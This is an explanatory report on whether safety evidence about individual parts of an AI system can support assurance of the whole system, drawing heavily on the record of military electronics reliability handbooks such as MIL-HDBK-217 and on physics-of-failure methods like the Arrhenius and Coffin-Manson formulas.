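# Whether safety evidence about components can add up to assurance of a whole AI system

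## What does it mean to infer a system's safety from evidence about its parts?

AI systems are mostly tested in pieces. A developer checks a model for dangerous abilities one at a time, such as skill at cyberattack or knowledge of pathogens. Separate tests cover the filters that block harmful requests, the software tools the model can operate and the people who review its output. These results are component-level evidence, which means findings about one part of a system or one capability of a model. A user or regulator needs system-level assurance, which is justified confidence that the whole system, in its real use, will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated limit. Engineers faced the gap between the two long before AI. Electronics engineers argued for decades over handbooks that predicted equipment reliability by summing the failure rates of parts, and safety engineers still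 disagree about how far such sums apply to anything that contains software.

Evidence that each part of a system is safe does not automatically show that the whole system is safe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an ordinary, hypothetical example of an AI assistant that tells technicians how to service equipment. The assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer version has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. The equipment gets the wrong treatment, though no part seems to have failed when examined alone.

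### Systems, parts and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which make up its environment. A system's components are themselves systems, bound together so that they interact, and they can be divided further until more detail is of no interest. The maintenance assistant is a system whose components include a document store, a search function and a language model. The technician who uses it can be counted as part of the system or part of its environment. If a misleading page of text leads the technician to do the wrong thing to a machine, that action is the system's own only when the technician is counted as part of it. Otherwise, the system has only produced the misleading text.

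A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. According to Avižienis and colleagues, this can happen either because the system does not meet its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. A search function with a corrupt index does not meet its specification. If the specification calls for the closest match to every query, the function can meet it and still fail its users by returning a superseded procedure. Not every internal error causes a failure. If the technician had noticed the date on the page, the mistake would have gone no further.

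A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has failed. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes the US military standard's definition: "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" resulting in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. If the old procedure omits a step that releases pressure from a pipe, the hazard is a pipe still under pressure when the technician opens it.

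The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or per demand, meaning each time someone calls on the system. One example in *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) uses a target of 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. If the rate λ is constant, the mean time between failures is 1/λ, here ten hours, and the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt), or about 90% for one hour. Hours are often the wrong unit for AI. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests miles for a self-driving car and the number of calls for an algorithm. The choice of denominator changes conclusions. When Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions on which test cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode, raw counts ranked the companies differently from events per mile.

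Any such rate depends on the operating profile, which is the mix of demands and conditions a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Musa and Ackerman advise testers to draw test cases in proportion to those frequencies. For example, a search function might find the right procedure 99.5% of the time for equipment with a settled manual and 90% of the time for equipment with a recently revised one. If revised manuals account for 5% of queries, the function is right about 99% of the time. If an overhaul of the manuals raises their share to 30%, the same function, unchanged, is right only about 96.7% of the time.

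Two components are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Two pressure gauges with separate power supplies may be nearly independent, but two gauges that share a supply are not, because a single power cut stops both.

A safety case is a document that sets out the argument from all this evidence to a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. For the maintenance assistant, a safety case might claim that technicians will carry out a superseded procedure on fewer than one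 job in 100,000. The argument would be based on how the document store retires old versions, with the test records attached as evidence.

Feakins and colleagues accept component-level analysis inside a safety case, but they object to splitting the case itself, because the steps of development affect one another. They object, for example, to writing a separate case for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that modern generative and agentic AI systems lack the well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on.

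### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of serious harm to users and their surroundings. People often treat reliability as a stand-in for safety, a habit that safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticizes in *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), a column in Communications of the ACM. A gun fired in an empty desert is reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded mall is unsafe even though the gun is just as reliable. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while polluting the land around it.

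In slides on the battery fires aboard the Boeing 787, Leveson (2019) recounts that the shutdown of various electronics also shut down the ventilation, which left no way to direct smoke out of the cabin. The software had met all its requirements, but those requirements were unsafe.

A system can just as easily be safe without being reliable. A maintenance assistant that answers one question in three and refers the rest to a supervisor does its job badly, but it sends nobody to a pressurised pipe. Pan and colleagues point out that an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) may still respond safely when it cannot finish a task, by abstaining or passing the problem to a person. This works only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for the flight controls of an aircraft in the air.

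Leveson holds that reliability and safety are different properties that sometimes conflict, while Pan and colleagues count safety as one of six dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness, predictability, recoverability and governability. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pan and colleagues also widen the meaning of failure to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use. A reliability figure based on that definition does provide evidence about safety, but only for the harms that somebody thought to include, and this limit is harder to forget when reliability and safety are kept as separate terms.

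Leveson goes further, arguing that a component's contribution to a hazard depends on how all the other components behave, so nobody can show that each part is safe in isolation and conclude that the whole is safe. In support, she cites hundreds of accident reports and writes that in virtually every case a probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not occur. But these reports cover only systems that had accidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such assessments are right. Her argument about interactions has to be judged without them, and it leaves open whether evidence about parts could support a conclusion about the whole once someone has also analysed the interactions.

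### Three things that go by the name of component-level evidence

In AI the phrase covers tests of quite different objects.

Some tests examine the parts of a deployed system: the model, the retrieval software, the tools, the human reviewer. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) distinguish such tests from evaluation of the whole system, which also covers the tools it can reach and how users interact with it. In their parking example, a good score for the object-recognition model does not establish that a self-driving car is safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. "Component" here has its ordinary engineering sense: a part that someone chose and connected to others, and whose connections they can draw in a diagram.

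Other tests examine a single safeguard, such as a filter on incoming requests or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A safeguard's score depends heavily on the requests or actions it is tested on. A filter that stops 98% of the harmful requests in a test set may stop far fewer from people who have studied the filter. When several safeguards are layered, harm gets through only if all of them miss it, unlike in a system that fails when any one part fails.

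Capability evaluations test what a model can do in one area, such as biology or cyberattack. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried", a term they define precisely for machine learning. On this account, a capability is a fact about how the entire model would perform on a class of tasks, not a piece of the model. Training produces one set of parameters that serves for both biology and programming, with no separate module for either.

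Research on the insides of language models mostly supports this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions. They identified the attention heads and MLP blocks (the main building blocks of such models) that mattered most for each task, then switched them off. On average, switching off a task's own units lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the units identified for another task. With a second method of identifying units, the difference was 5.4 points. Individual neurons, which are far smaller units, separated the tasks much better, but the neurons that mattered varied from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in any single example.

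The models were small, the tasks were simple, and the two methods often disagreed about which units mattered. The result is therefore evidence that current tools do not find a separable part for each capability, but it does not prove that no such parts exist. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that an attention head shared between tasks responds to different facts, and influences later components differently, when only the task changes.

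Scores on different capabilities are also positively correlated across models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single statistical factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 language models on ten common benchmarks. This is a reason not to count ten benchmark results as ten separate pieces of evidence. The analysis compares models with one another and does not cover dangerous capabilities, so it cannot establish how two abilities would combine inside one model.

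Inferring a model's safety from capability evaluations is therefore different from reasoning about the parts of a machine, because the tester is generalising from a sample of the model's behaviour to the rest of it. The designer of the maintenance assistant can list its parts and how they connect, and a calculation can start from there. A list of capabilities covers only the tasks that testers thought to set. No design document shows that the list is complete, or what the model can do when it uses several capabilities at once.

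### The simplest calculation

For parts in the ordinary sense there is a textbook starting point. Treat the maintenance assistant as four parts that must all work: the search function, a software tool that identifies the machine, the language model, and the technician who checks the answer. Suppose tests show that each is right on 99% of demands. If failures are independent, the probability that all four are right on the same demand is

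0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961,

or about 96.1%. Roughly four jobs in a hundred go wrong, where each part taken alone goes wrong on one. To bring the whole system back up to 99%, every part would have to be right on about 99.75% of demands. Adding the four failure probabilities gives 4%, almost the same answer, and the reliability handbooks rested on a sum of this kind, with failure rates in place of percentages.

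The figure of 96.1% depends on four assumptions:

- The parts fail independently. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is support for conditional independence, meaning independence once the circumstances of the demand are fixed. Parts that fail together need a different calculation.
- The mix of demands in use matches the mix in the tests. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system that learns from one university hospital's patients and then goes to work in a hospital with very different ones. Machine learning tends to do worst on rare cases, so errors rise when rare cases become common.
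- The list of failures is complete. A test can count only what its authors defined as a failure.
- The parts do no harm by interacting while each works as intended. A later column on certification in Communications of the ACM describes accidents of this type as the most common where software is involved.

The maintenance job with the superseded procedure shows how much depends on the last two. The search function returned a document that matched the query, the tool identified the right machine, the model reported what the document contained, and the technician found that the answer agreed with the procedure on the screen. If those are the tests, the job counts among the 96.1% that succeed. A careful engineer would require the search function to return only current procedures, which would make this job a search failure, but somebody has to think of superseded procedures before any test can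 count them as failures.

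## How did reliability handbooks add up part failure rates, and how accurate were they?

American military engineers added up part failure rates for decades, and they left enough records to compare their predictions with what later happened in the field. They used MIL-HDBK-217, a US Department of Defense handbook that lists failure rates for electronic parts and factors for adjusting them.

### From vacuum tubes to contracts

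The method dates from the era of vacuum tubes, which did the work of transistors in early electronics and failed more often than any other component in Second World War equipment. Military buyers began to ask for component tests before full production, and then for reliability estimates of equipment before it was built. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) traces the first published models to RCA, a large tube manufacturer. The handbook itself dates from 1961, according to *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2017).

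An article critical of the handbooks, in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, says the government wanted a single standard because procurement officers could not compare rival designs, or check a system with components from several firms, if each supplier predicted reliability from its own data. Accuracy mattered less than consistency. The 1965 edition gave every monolithic integrated circuit (a circuit on a single silicon chip) the same rate of 0.4 failures per million hours, regardless of its function, manufacturer or operating temperature.

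Contracts often cited the handbook, which left suppliers little freedom to use anything else, and other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared. In the 1980s the telephone and car industries wrote their own versions. The telephone version came from Bell Communications Research (Bellcore) and Bell Labs, whose 1950s work on tube reliability for the Navy had led to the original handbook. A Chinese military version appeared in 1987.

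A different school, physics of failure, models the processes that make parts fail. It held its first symposium in 1962, but its models never entered the handbook. The handbook's revisers found them too complex, and some of the manufacturing data needed for better chip models were trade secrets.

### The calculation

To make a prediction, an engineer looks up a base failure rate for each part, multiplies it by adjustment factors, adds the results over all the parts, and inverts the total to get a mean time between failures (MTBF):

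λ(part) = base rate × temperature factor × environment factor × quality factor × …

λ(equipment) = sum of λ(part) over all parts

The current edition, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), offers this in two versions. The parts-count method suits an early design or a bid, and needs little more than the number of parts of each kind, their quality grade and the type of environment. The part-stress method comes later, when the engineer knows the temperatures and electrical loads. For a logic chip its formula is

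λ = (C₁π_T + C₂π_E) π_Q π_L failures per million hours,

where C₁ reflects the complexity of the silicon and C₂ that of the package around it. The π terms are the factors for temperature, environment, quality and "learning", which covers how well established the part is. For one common family of digital chips, C₁ rises from 0.010 for a chip with up to 100 logic gates to 0.29 for one with more than 30,000.

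Take an invented circuit board with 80 parts, whose rates already include every factor:

| Part | Number | Failures per million hours, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 50 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Capacitors | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Chips | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Whole board | 80 | | 1.3 |

The MTBF is 1,000,000 / 1.3, or about 769,000 hours. If the chips are of a lower grade with a quality factor of 5, their share rises to 5.0, the total rises to 5.3, and the MTBF falls to about 189,000 hours. Changing that one entry, which applies to ten of the board's eighty parts, cuts the predicted MTBF by a factor of about four.

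An MTBF of 769,000 hours, or nearly 88 years, does not mean that a board will last that long. Economou (2004), in *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions*, advises readers to convert such figures into failures per year. If a thousand of these boards run continuously, the predicted number of failures is about 11 a year with the better chips and about 46 with the cheaper ones. The formula does not account for wear, which might destroy every board long before 88 years have passed.

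The sum treats every part failure as a failure of the equipment, and it has no term for failures that begin anywhere except in a part. The handbook's compilers estimated the factors from records of field failures using regression, a statistical method for working out how much each of several variables contributes to an outcome. Records were scarce, so they kept the incomplete ones and treated "missing" as a separate category.

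Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, describes a problem this caused. The regression assumed that part quality and environment varied independently, but the military put the best parts in the harshest places. If excellent parts in fighter aircraft and ordinary parts in offices fail equally often, that could mean that quality and environment both matter a great deal and cancel out, or that neither matters much. The handbook gives a number for each factor even though the data cannot separate their effects.

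### Predictions against field results

In 1987 the US Army tested candidates for SINCGARS, a combat radio, from nine vendors. The figures below are the mean times between failures (MTBFs), in hours, that Peter and colleagues reprint from a 1993 paper, with the ratio added.

| Vendor | Predicted | Observed | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
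| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six of the nine radios failed more often than predicted, vendor E's 39 times as often. Vendor F's radio failed a third as often as predicted. The predictions differed by at most a factor of four, but the worst radio failed 135 times as often as the best. Vendors D and E had identical predictions, but E's radio failed twelve times as often as D's.

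The predictions gave some indication of which radio was better, but not much. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.5 for this table. In 24 of the 35 pairs of vendors with different predictions, the vendor with the higher prediction had the better radio, compared with the 17 or 18 that coin tosses would get right on average. With only nine vendors, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven, so we can't tell from this table whether the predictions were better than chance.

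A much wider survey had similar results. For *Reliability Predictions* (2013), Jais, Werner and Das asked agencies across the Department of Defense for the predicted and demonstrated MTBFs of their systems, which included communications equipment, missile launchers and aviation trainers. They kept only predictions that came purely from the handbook or its descendants. Every prediction was too high, at between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated MTBF. Jais, Werner and Das also calculated rank correlations and concluded that the predictions could not be used to compare systems.

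Outside that survey, predictions often err in the opposite direction and understate reliability. Peter and colleagues collect results for 14 products, including engine controls, cockpit equipment, disk drives and office computers. Measured MTBFs ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted ones, and 12 of the 14 products did better than predicted. An aircraft yaw damper, which steadies the plane's side-to-side motion, was predicted to average 4,600 hours between failures and achieved about 56,000.

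These figures call for some care because Peter, Das and Pecht work at a University of Maryland centre that develops physics-of-failure methods, and Das also co-wrote the Army survey and the 2017 paper on avionics. Their text misstates results in their own table. It puts the field MTBFs of office workstations and PC servers "three orders of magnitude" above prediction, but the table gives ratios of 11.8 and 7.5. It also describes computer products measured at Tandem Computers as less reliable than predicted, but the table shows them to be two to five times more reliable, and Pandian and colleagues later reported that Tandem's products always beat their predictions. The table is more trustworthy than the text. The 14 products are not a random sample, so they cannot show how large a typical error is. Pecht co-wrote the source of three of the results, including the only two in which a product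 did worse than predicted. But nine of the others come from papers by other researchers, and all nine products ran at least twice as long between failures as predicted. The Army's radio test found large errors in both directions.

The military and civil results probably differ for several reasons. The handbook estimates the reliability of a mature design, but some of the military equipment was new and still had undiscovered design faults. Contractors bidding for work also had an incentive to predict high reliability, and they could raise the prediction somewhat through their choice of factors.

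Handbooks also give different failure rates for the same equipment. Nicholls used eight older methods to predict the failure rate of one circuit card at a fixed ground site at 70°C. The predictions ranged from 2.59 to 275.70 failures per million hours, or an MTBF of about 386,000 hours down to 3,600. Two successive issues of the Bellcore standard differed fivefold. Electronics Cooling reports a more extreme case, in which different handbooks gave anything from 700 to 4,240,460 failures per billion hours for a board with seventy memory chips. That is a range from 163 years between failures to about ten days.

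### Why the predictions went wrong

Parts accounted for a shrinking share of failures. Peter and colleagues describe a review of field returns in which parts accounted for about half the failures of certain avionics systems in 1971, but a negligible share in avionics that had entered service some years before 1990. In two surveys from the 1990s, parts accounted for 22% and 16% of electronic system failures. Other causes included faulty design, manufacturing errors, misuse and software. The published percentages add up to only 80% and 72%, so some failures are missing. Some of these may be units that were returned for repair and then worked normally, which Electronics Cooling describes as common. Parts account for about 28% and 22% of the failures that are listed.

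Suppose the part failure rates for the invented board are exactly right, and parts cause 22% of all its failures. The true total is then 1.3 / 0.22, or about 5.9 failures per million hours, and the MTBF is 169,000 hours instead of 769,000. Adding up the part rates therefore overstates the MTBF by a factor of 4.5. If parts cause only 16% of failures, the factor is a little over 6. Errors of this size would account for the shortfall of several of the SINCGARS radios, though not for E's.

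Old data pushed the answer the other way, because manufacturers improved chips faster than engineers could collect field failures, analyse them and publish new rates. In the most notorious case, the handbook's formula fitted memory chips that stored about 4,000 bits. When engineers extended it to 64K chips, which held sixteen times as much and were already common, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. A new edition in 1979 patched the formula. According to Pandian and colleagues, the complexity factors for one type of memory chip later fell twentyfold between one edition and the next. The connector models went more than twenty years without an update.

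When the handbook had no entry for a new component, engineers used the nearest old one, so a good new part was given the failure rate of a worse predecessor. The bias was strongest against ordinary commercial parts, because the quality factor favored parts that met military specifications. Meanwhile, the military was becoming a minor customer. *Defense Electronics Product Reliability Requirements* (Rolfe, Brown and Nash, 1997) cites a Pentagon planning group's estimate that the military share of the microelectronics market would drop from 16% in 1975 to 1.7% in 1995.

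The formulas had no separate terms for some of the stresses that break electronics. Repeated heating and cooling, vibration, and bending all crack solder joints, but the temperature factor covered only steady temperature. Everything else went into an environment factor with categories such as "ground benign" and "ground mobile", which were so broad that two devices in the same category could face very different conditions. The 1991 revision cut the number of categories from 27 to 14. As early as 1969, an engineer named Codier called the whole procedure "a flimsy house of cards" and complained that the people maintaining it were defining new constants whose values nobody could determine.

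When a formula leaves out a stress, its estimate is less accurate, and designers who work to improve that estimate can introduce new failures. Electronics Cooling reports that the Comanche helicopter's developers had to keep its electronics below a specified temperature, under a reliability procedure that used the handbook's approach. At one time this required cooling at temperatures as low as −40°C. The predicted failure rate improved, but in the real helicopter the repeated swings between cold and warm caused water to condense on the electronics and led to new kinds of failure.

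A failure rate also doesn't identify the failure mechanism, the causal process behind the failure. When a batch of radio-frequency amplifiers failed at Westinghouse, X-rays showed that a wire's insulation had rubbed through against the package as the device warmed and cooled. Every amplifier with that layout was at risk, and the remedy was to change the design or inspect for the fault. An engineer who had only a failure rate would have expected occasional failures and ordered spares, without knowing that the layout was at fault.

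Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that failure rates are constant. Under a constant rate, a board that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real equipment often fails more at first, as manufacturing defects show up, then less, and then more again as it wears out, a pattern called the bathtub curve. Tests from the early 1960s already showed rates that fell with age. Defenders of the constant rate dismissed these results as anomalies, and some later suggested, without supporting analysis, that contrary data were fraudulent. Electronics Cooling gives a plausible explanation of why rates had once looked constant: early records mixed equipment of different ages and included accidents, botched repairs and wrong operating hours, which together produced a roughly constant rate.

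Peter and colleagues go too far in claiming that this assumption alone makes every such method useless for predicting field reliability. Suppose 4% of a product's units fail in its first year and 1% in each of the next two. Assuming a constant 2% a year gets the timing wrong but the three-year total right. Economou makes a similar point about telecom equipment, which manufacturers typically sell and support for two to five years, before most parts begin to wear out. The approximation becomes inaccurate for a ten-year product, and he warns that a firm may buy spares too early and find them past their shelf life when it needs them. High early failure rates could explain part of the shortfall in the new SINCGARS radios, but they do not explain how the same method could be 39 times too high for one vendor and three times too low for another.

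### The defence of handbook predictions

*Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* is meant to provide a common basis for predictions during military purchasing and for comparing "related or competitive designs". Its cover carries a warning that the handbook is for guidance only and should not be cited as a requirement. The warning dates from 1995, when the chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Standards Improvement Council asked for it. By then, contracts had been citing the handbook for decades. Morris, a proponent of the handbook, wrote in 1990 that it is not intended to predict field reliability and in general does not do so very well. He also advised against attaching confidence intervals to its results, because the underlying data were so fragmentary.

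Economou, an engineer at a maker of network equipment, argues that predictions are useful before a prototype exists, when there is nothing to test. A firm can estimate reliability quickly and cheaply from a parts list and published failure rates, then use the estimate to choose between designs, set a warranty period, price repairs or decide how many spares to stock. He expects the prediction to lose value quickly once prototypes are available, and he does not recommend it for proving or improving reliability in the field.

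Several of these uses require an estimate of the actual failure rate, not just a comparison of designs. A firm that stocks spares for a thousand boards, for example, has to know whether to expect 11 failures a year or 46. Economou corrects the prediction using experience with earlier products. In his example, based on products from several telecom companies, the predicted failure rate was 5% and the field rate was about 2%, so the firm divides the prediction for its next product by 2.5. He reports that such corrections have come within 20% of the true figure. He altered the numbers to protect the companies and left out customer errors and the occasional batch of bad parts, so the example is more an illustration than a measurement. The procedure is still sensible when the new product resembles the old one and comes from the same factory. Its accuracy comes from the field data on the earlier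 product, so a firm without such data can't use it.

The one claim the record can test is that predictions are good for comparing designs, and the results are poor. The Army's SINCGARS purchase compared competing designs for one job, as the handbook describes, and the predictions put about two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have done fairly well, getting the second-best one. A buyer who set a threshold of 2,000 hours would have rejected vendor C, whose radio was the third best, and accepted vendor E, whose radio was the worst. The later Army survey found no basis for comparisons, though it covered systems of very different kinds, which is a harder test than the one the handbook describes.

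Even a narrower comparison depends on the choice of handbook. Nicholls calculated each failure rate for the circuit card in two environments. Moving the card from a "ground benign" site to a "ground fixed" one made no difference to the predicted rate under one British Telecom standard, doubled it under the later Bellcore issue, and multiplied it by about 4.5 under the current military handbook. None of the methods rated the harsher site as better, but they disagree on how much worse it is, and therefore on how much an engineer should spend to avoid it.

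This evidence does not rule out using a handbook to compare two versions of one circuit, mainly because the published comparisons do not test that use. When a single team makes the comparison, both versions share the same software, factory and maintenance crew, so the failures that the handbook ignores may largely cancel out. A version with fewer parts running at lower temperatures may well be the better one. But the handbook offers no way to tell when those failures don't cancel out, and the Comanche's cooling system shows that an improvement on paper can be harmful in the aircraft.

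### The handbook and its successors in 2025 and 2026

Official efforts to get rid of the handbook began in 1996, when the US Army barred it from requests for proposals, saying it was unreliable and could produce misleading predictions. General Motors adopted the same policy. Rolfe and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the Pentagon planned to cancel the handbook once a non-government replacement became available. Yet in a 2008 survey by a Navy centre, 80% of respondents were still using it.

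The handbook remains in use in the space industry. Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts*, report that satellite contracts often demand a single probability of success over the design life. Suppliers commonly show compliance with rates from the 1995 edition, which is still the latest, although the paper reports that the industry knows these rates are wrong. The group includes engineers from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, so the handbook's users share the opinion of its academic critics. They still consider it helpful for comparing alternative architectures early in a design, and adequate for resistors and capacitors built to military specifications.

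The successors fix some of the faults. 217Plus, released in 2006 and updated in 2015, replaces the single multiplied rate with a sum of separate rates for operation, environment, power and temperature cycling, electrical accidents and solder joints, each with its own factors. This prevents the absurd totals that result when every multiplier is at its maximum. 217Plus then adjusts the total for the quality of the company's design, manufacturing and management, and lets the user combine the result with test and field data.

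Nicholls, who worked for the centre that published 217Plus, cites three favourable comparisons with field results, all for its predecessor, PRISM. In the best of these, engineers at Raytheon found that predictions were within 3% of the observed failure rate for two military aircraft units and within 18% for a third. The difference fell below 0.6% after they blended experience data into the predictions, but predictions that already include field results would be expected to match them closely. In another comparison, Northrop Grumman's first predictions were too optimistic, but they improved when engineers replaced the default stresses with more realistic ones. The adjustment for company processes, which depends on someone's grading of the organisation, also has a large effect. For Nicholls's circuit card at the fixed site, the predicted rate ranges from 0.37 failures per million hours with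 the best commercial practice to 24.27 with the worst, a factor of 66. This range reflects how much reliability depends on factors outside the parts list, but it also makes the prediction very sensitive to the grader's judgement.

Telcordia SR-332, the descendant of the Bellcore standard, is designed to overestimate failure rates. Its generic rate for each device is an upper limit, with a 90% chance that the true rate is lower. Adding these limits makes the total even more cautious, because the parts are unlikely to all be near their limits at once. This helps explain why Economou's telecom predictions were too high. Kosinski and colleagues discuss Issue 4 of the standard.

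FIDES, which French aerospace and defence companies developed for their defence ministry, departs furthest from the original handbook. It is the only method that identifies failure mechanisms among the five in a comparison Peter and colleagues adapted from an engineering standard. It also accounts for conditions in storage, transport and maintenance as well as in use, and includes an audit of the manufacturer. Its current guide dates from July 2023. Like the others, it assumes a constant failure rate for a part's useful life, and Kosinski and colleagues caution that none of these tools models wear-out. They note that wear-out has rarely been a problem for electronics, even on 15-year satellite missions, but some newer parts may not have been designed to last that long.

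They advise ranking the sources of data, with results from parts already in orbit first, life tests on the ground second, and handbooks third. A new part has no record in orbit, and manufacturers' life tests typically cover the silicon but not the package around it. An engineer who cannot run further tests therefore has to use a handbook for the package.

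## What did physics-of-failure analysis do differently, and what did it leave unsolved?

Physics-of-failure analysis looks at how a particular item can break and estimates how long that will take under the stresses the item will meet, whereas a handbook prediction relies on how often similar parts have failed. For example, a chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm, so every change of temperature shears the solder that joins them. After enough changes, a crack forms and grows until the connection fails. An engineer who knows this can estimate how large the temperature swings will be and how many of them the solder can survive, even if nobody has kept a failure record for that chip.

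### From a failure site to a predicted life

In the procedure that Pandian and colleagues outline, engineers first identify where an item could fail, how it would fail (the mode) and the physical process that would cause the failure (the mechanism). For the solder, the site is a joint at the corner of the chip, where the strain is greatest, the mode is an open circuit, and the mechanism is fatigue. They then choose a model for each mechanism, usually a formula that gives the time to failure from materials, dimensions and stresses. They measure those inputs and find out how much each one varies between units and between users. Because the inputs vary, the model gives a distribution of lifetimes, which the engineers compare with the requirement, for example that no more than 1% of units fail within ten years. If the design falls short, they know which joint to change.

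Small variations in a component can greatly change its predicted life. Oguibe and Williams (1999), in *Reliability assessment of a digital electronic board assembly using the physics-of-failure approach*, modelled an aerospace computer board whose temperature swung between −20 and 60°C. For one chip, they calculated a life of 22 on-off cycles with solder 0.076 mm high and 74 cycles with solder 0.127 mm high. Adding about 0.05 mm of solder more than tripled the predicted life, so an engineer who knew only the average solder height could not tell when the first boards would fail.

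### Two formulas for heat damage

Steady heat speeds up many chemical and physical changes, including corrosion and the drift of metal atoms along a chip's wiring. The Arrhenius formula gives the time to failure as

t = A e^(E/kT),

where T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), A is a constant for the item, and E is the activation energy, the minimum energy that the change requires. Lindsey (2024), in *NASA Methodology for Physics of Failure-Based Reliability Assessments Handbook*, prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make hot parts last longer. Her formula for comparing two temperatures is correct, and it is the one engineers mostly use:

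acceleration factor = e^[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

An acceleration factor of 10 means that one hour of testing ages the item as much as ten hours of use.

The Coffin-Manson formula covers fatigue from changing temperature, which the Arrhenius formula leaves out. In its simplified form,

acceleration factor = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^m,

where ΔT is the size of the temperature swing and m depends on the material. Lindsey gives values of 1 to 3 for ductile metals, 3 to 5 for the alloys common in chips, and 6 to 8 for brittle materials such as ceramics. Suppose a joint breaks after 500 laboratory swings of 120 degrees, and the product will go through one 40-degree swing a day. With m = 2, each test swing does as much damage as 3² = 9 swings in use, and the predicted life is 4,500 days, or about 12 years. With m = 4 the same test result becomes 111 years, and with m = 7 about 3,000 years. A later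 version of the formula, by Norris and Landzberg, also accounts for the frequency of the swings and the peak temperature.

Variation between users now affects the result. If m = 2, a joint that survives 4,500 swings of 40 degrees will survive 3,650 swings of about 44 degrees, which is one swing a day for the required ten years. If 10% of customers keep the product somewhere with larger swings, roughly 10% of units will fail before ten years, even though a unit in typical conditions comfortably lasts that long. Variation in the joints would spread the failures further.

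### What an accelerated test assumes

A manufacturer that wants ten years of evidence before it sells a chip has to speed up the ageing. The standard test runs chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C or more. How much use at 55°C those hours represent depends entirely on the activation energy:

| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Acceleration factor, 55 to 125°C | Use represented by 1,000 test hours |
|---|---|---|
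| 1.0 | about 500 | 57 years |
| 0.7 | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 9 months |
| −0.1 | 0.54 | 22 days |

Engineers who do not know which mechanism will cause the failures commonly assume an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. If the true value is 0.3, they overstate the chip's life twelvefold. This mistake is easy to make because activation energies vary widely. The values that Pandian and colleagues collect run from 0.3 to 2.3 electronvolts overall, and from 0.3 to 2 for a single mechanism, the gradual breakdown of a chip's insulating layers.

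The last row of the table is a real case too. Wyrwas, Condra and Hava, in *Accurate Quantitative Physics-of-Failure Approach to Integrated Circuit Reliability*, describe hot carrier injection, in which the electric field inside a transistor drives electrons into its insulation. This happens faster in the cold, with an activation energy between −0.2 and −0.1, so a thousand hours in the oven causes less of this damage than a thousand hours of ordinary use.

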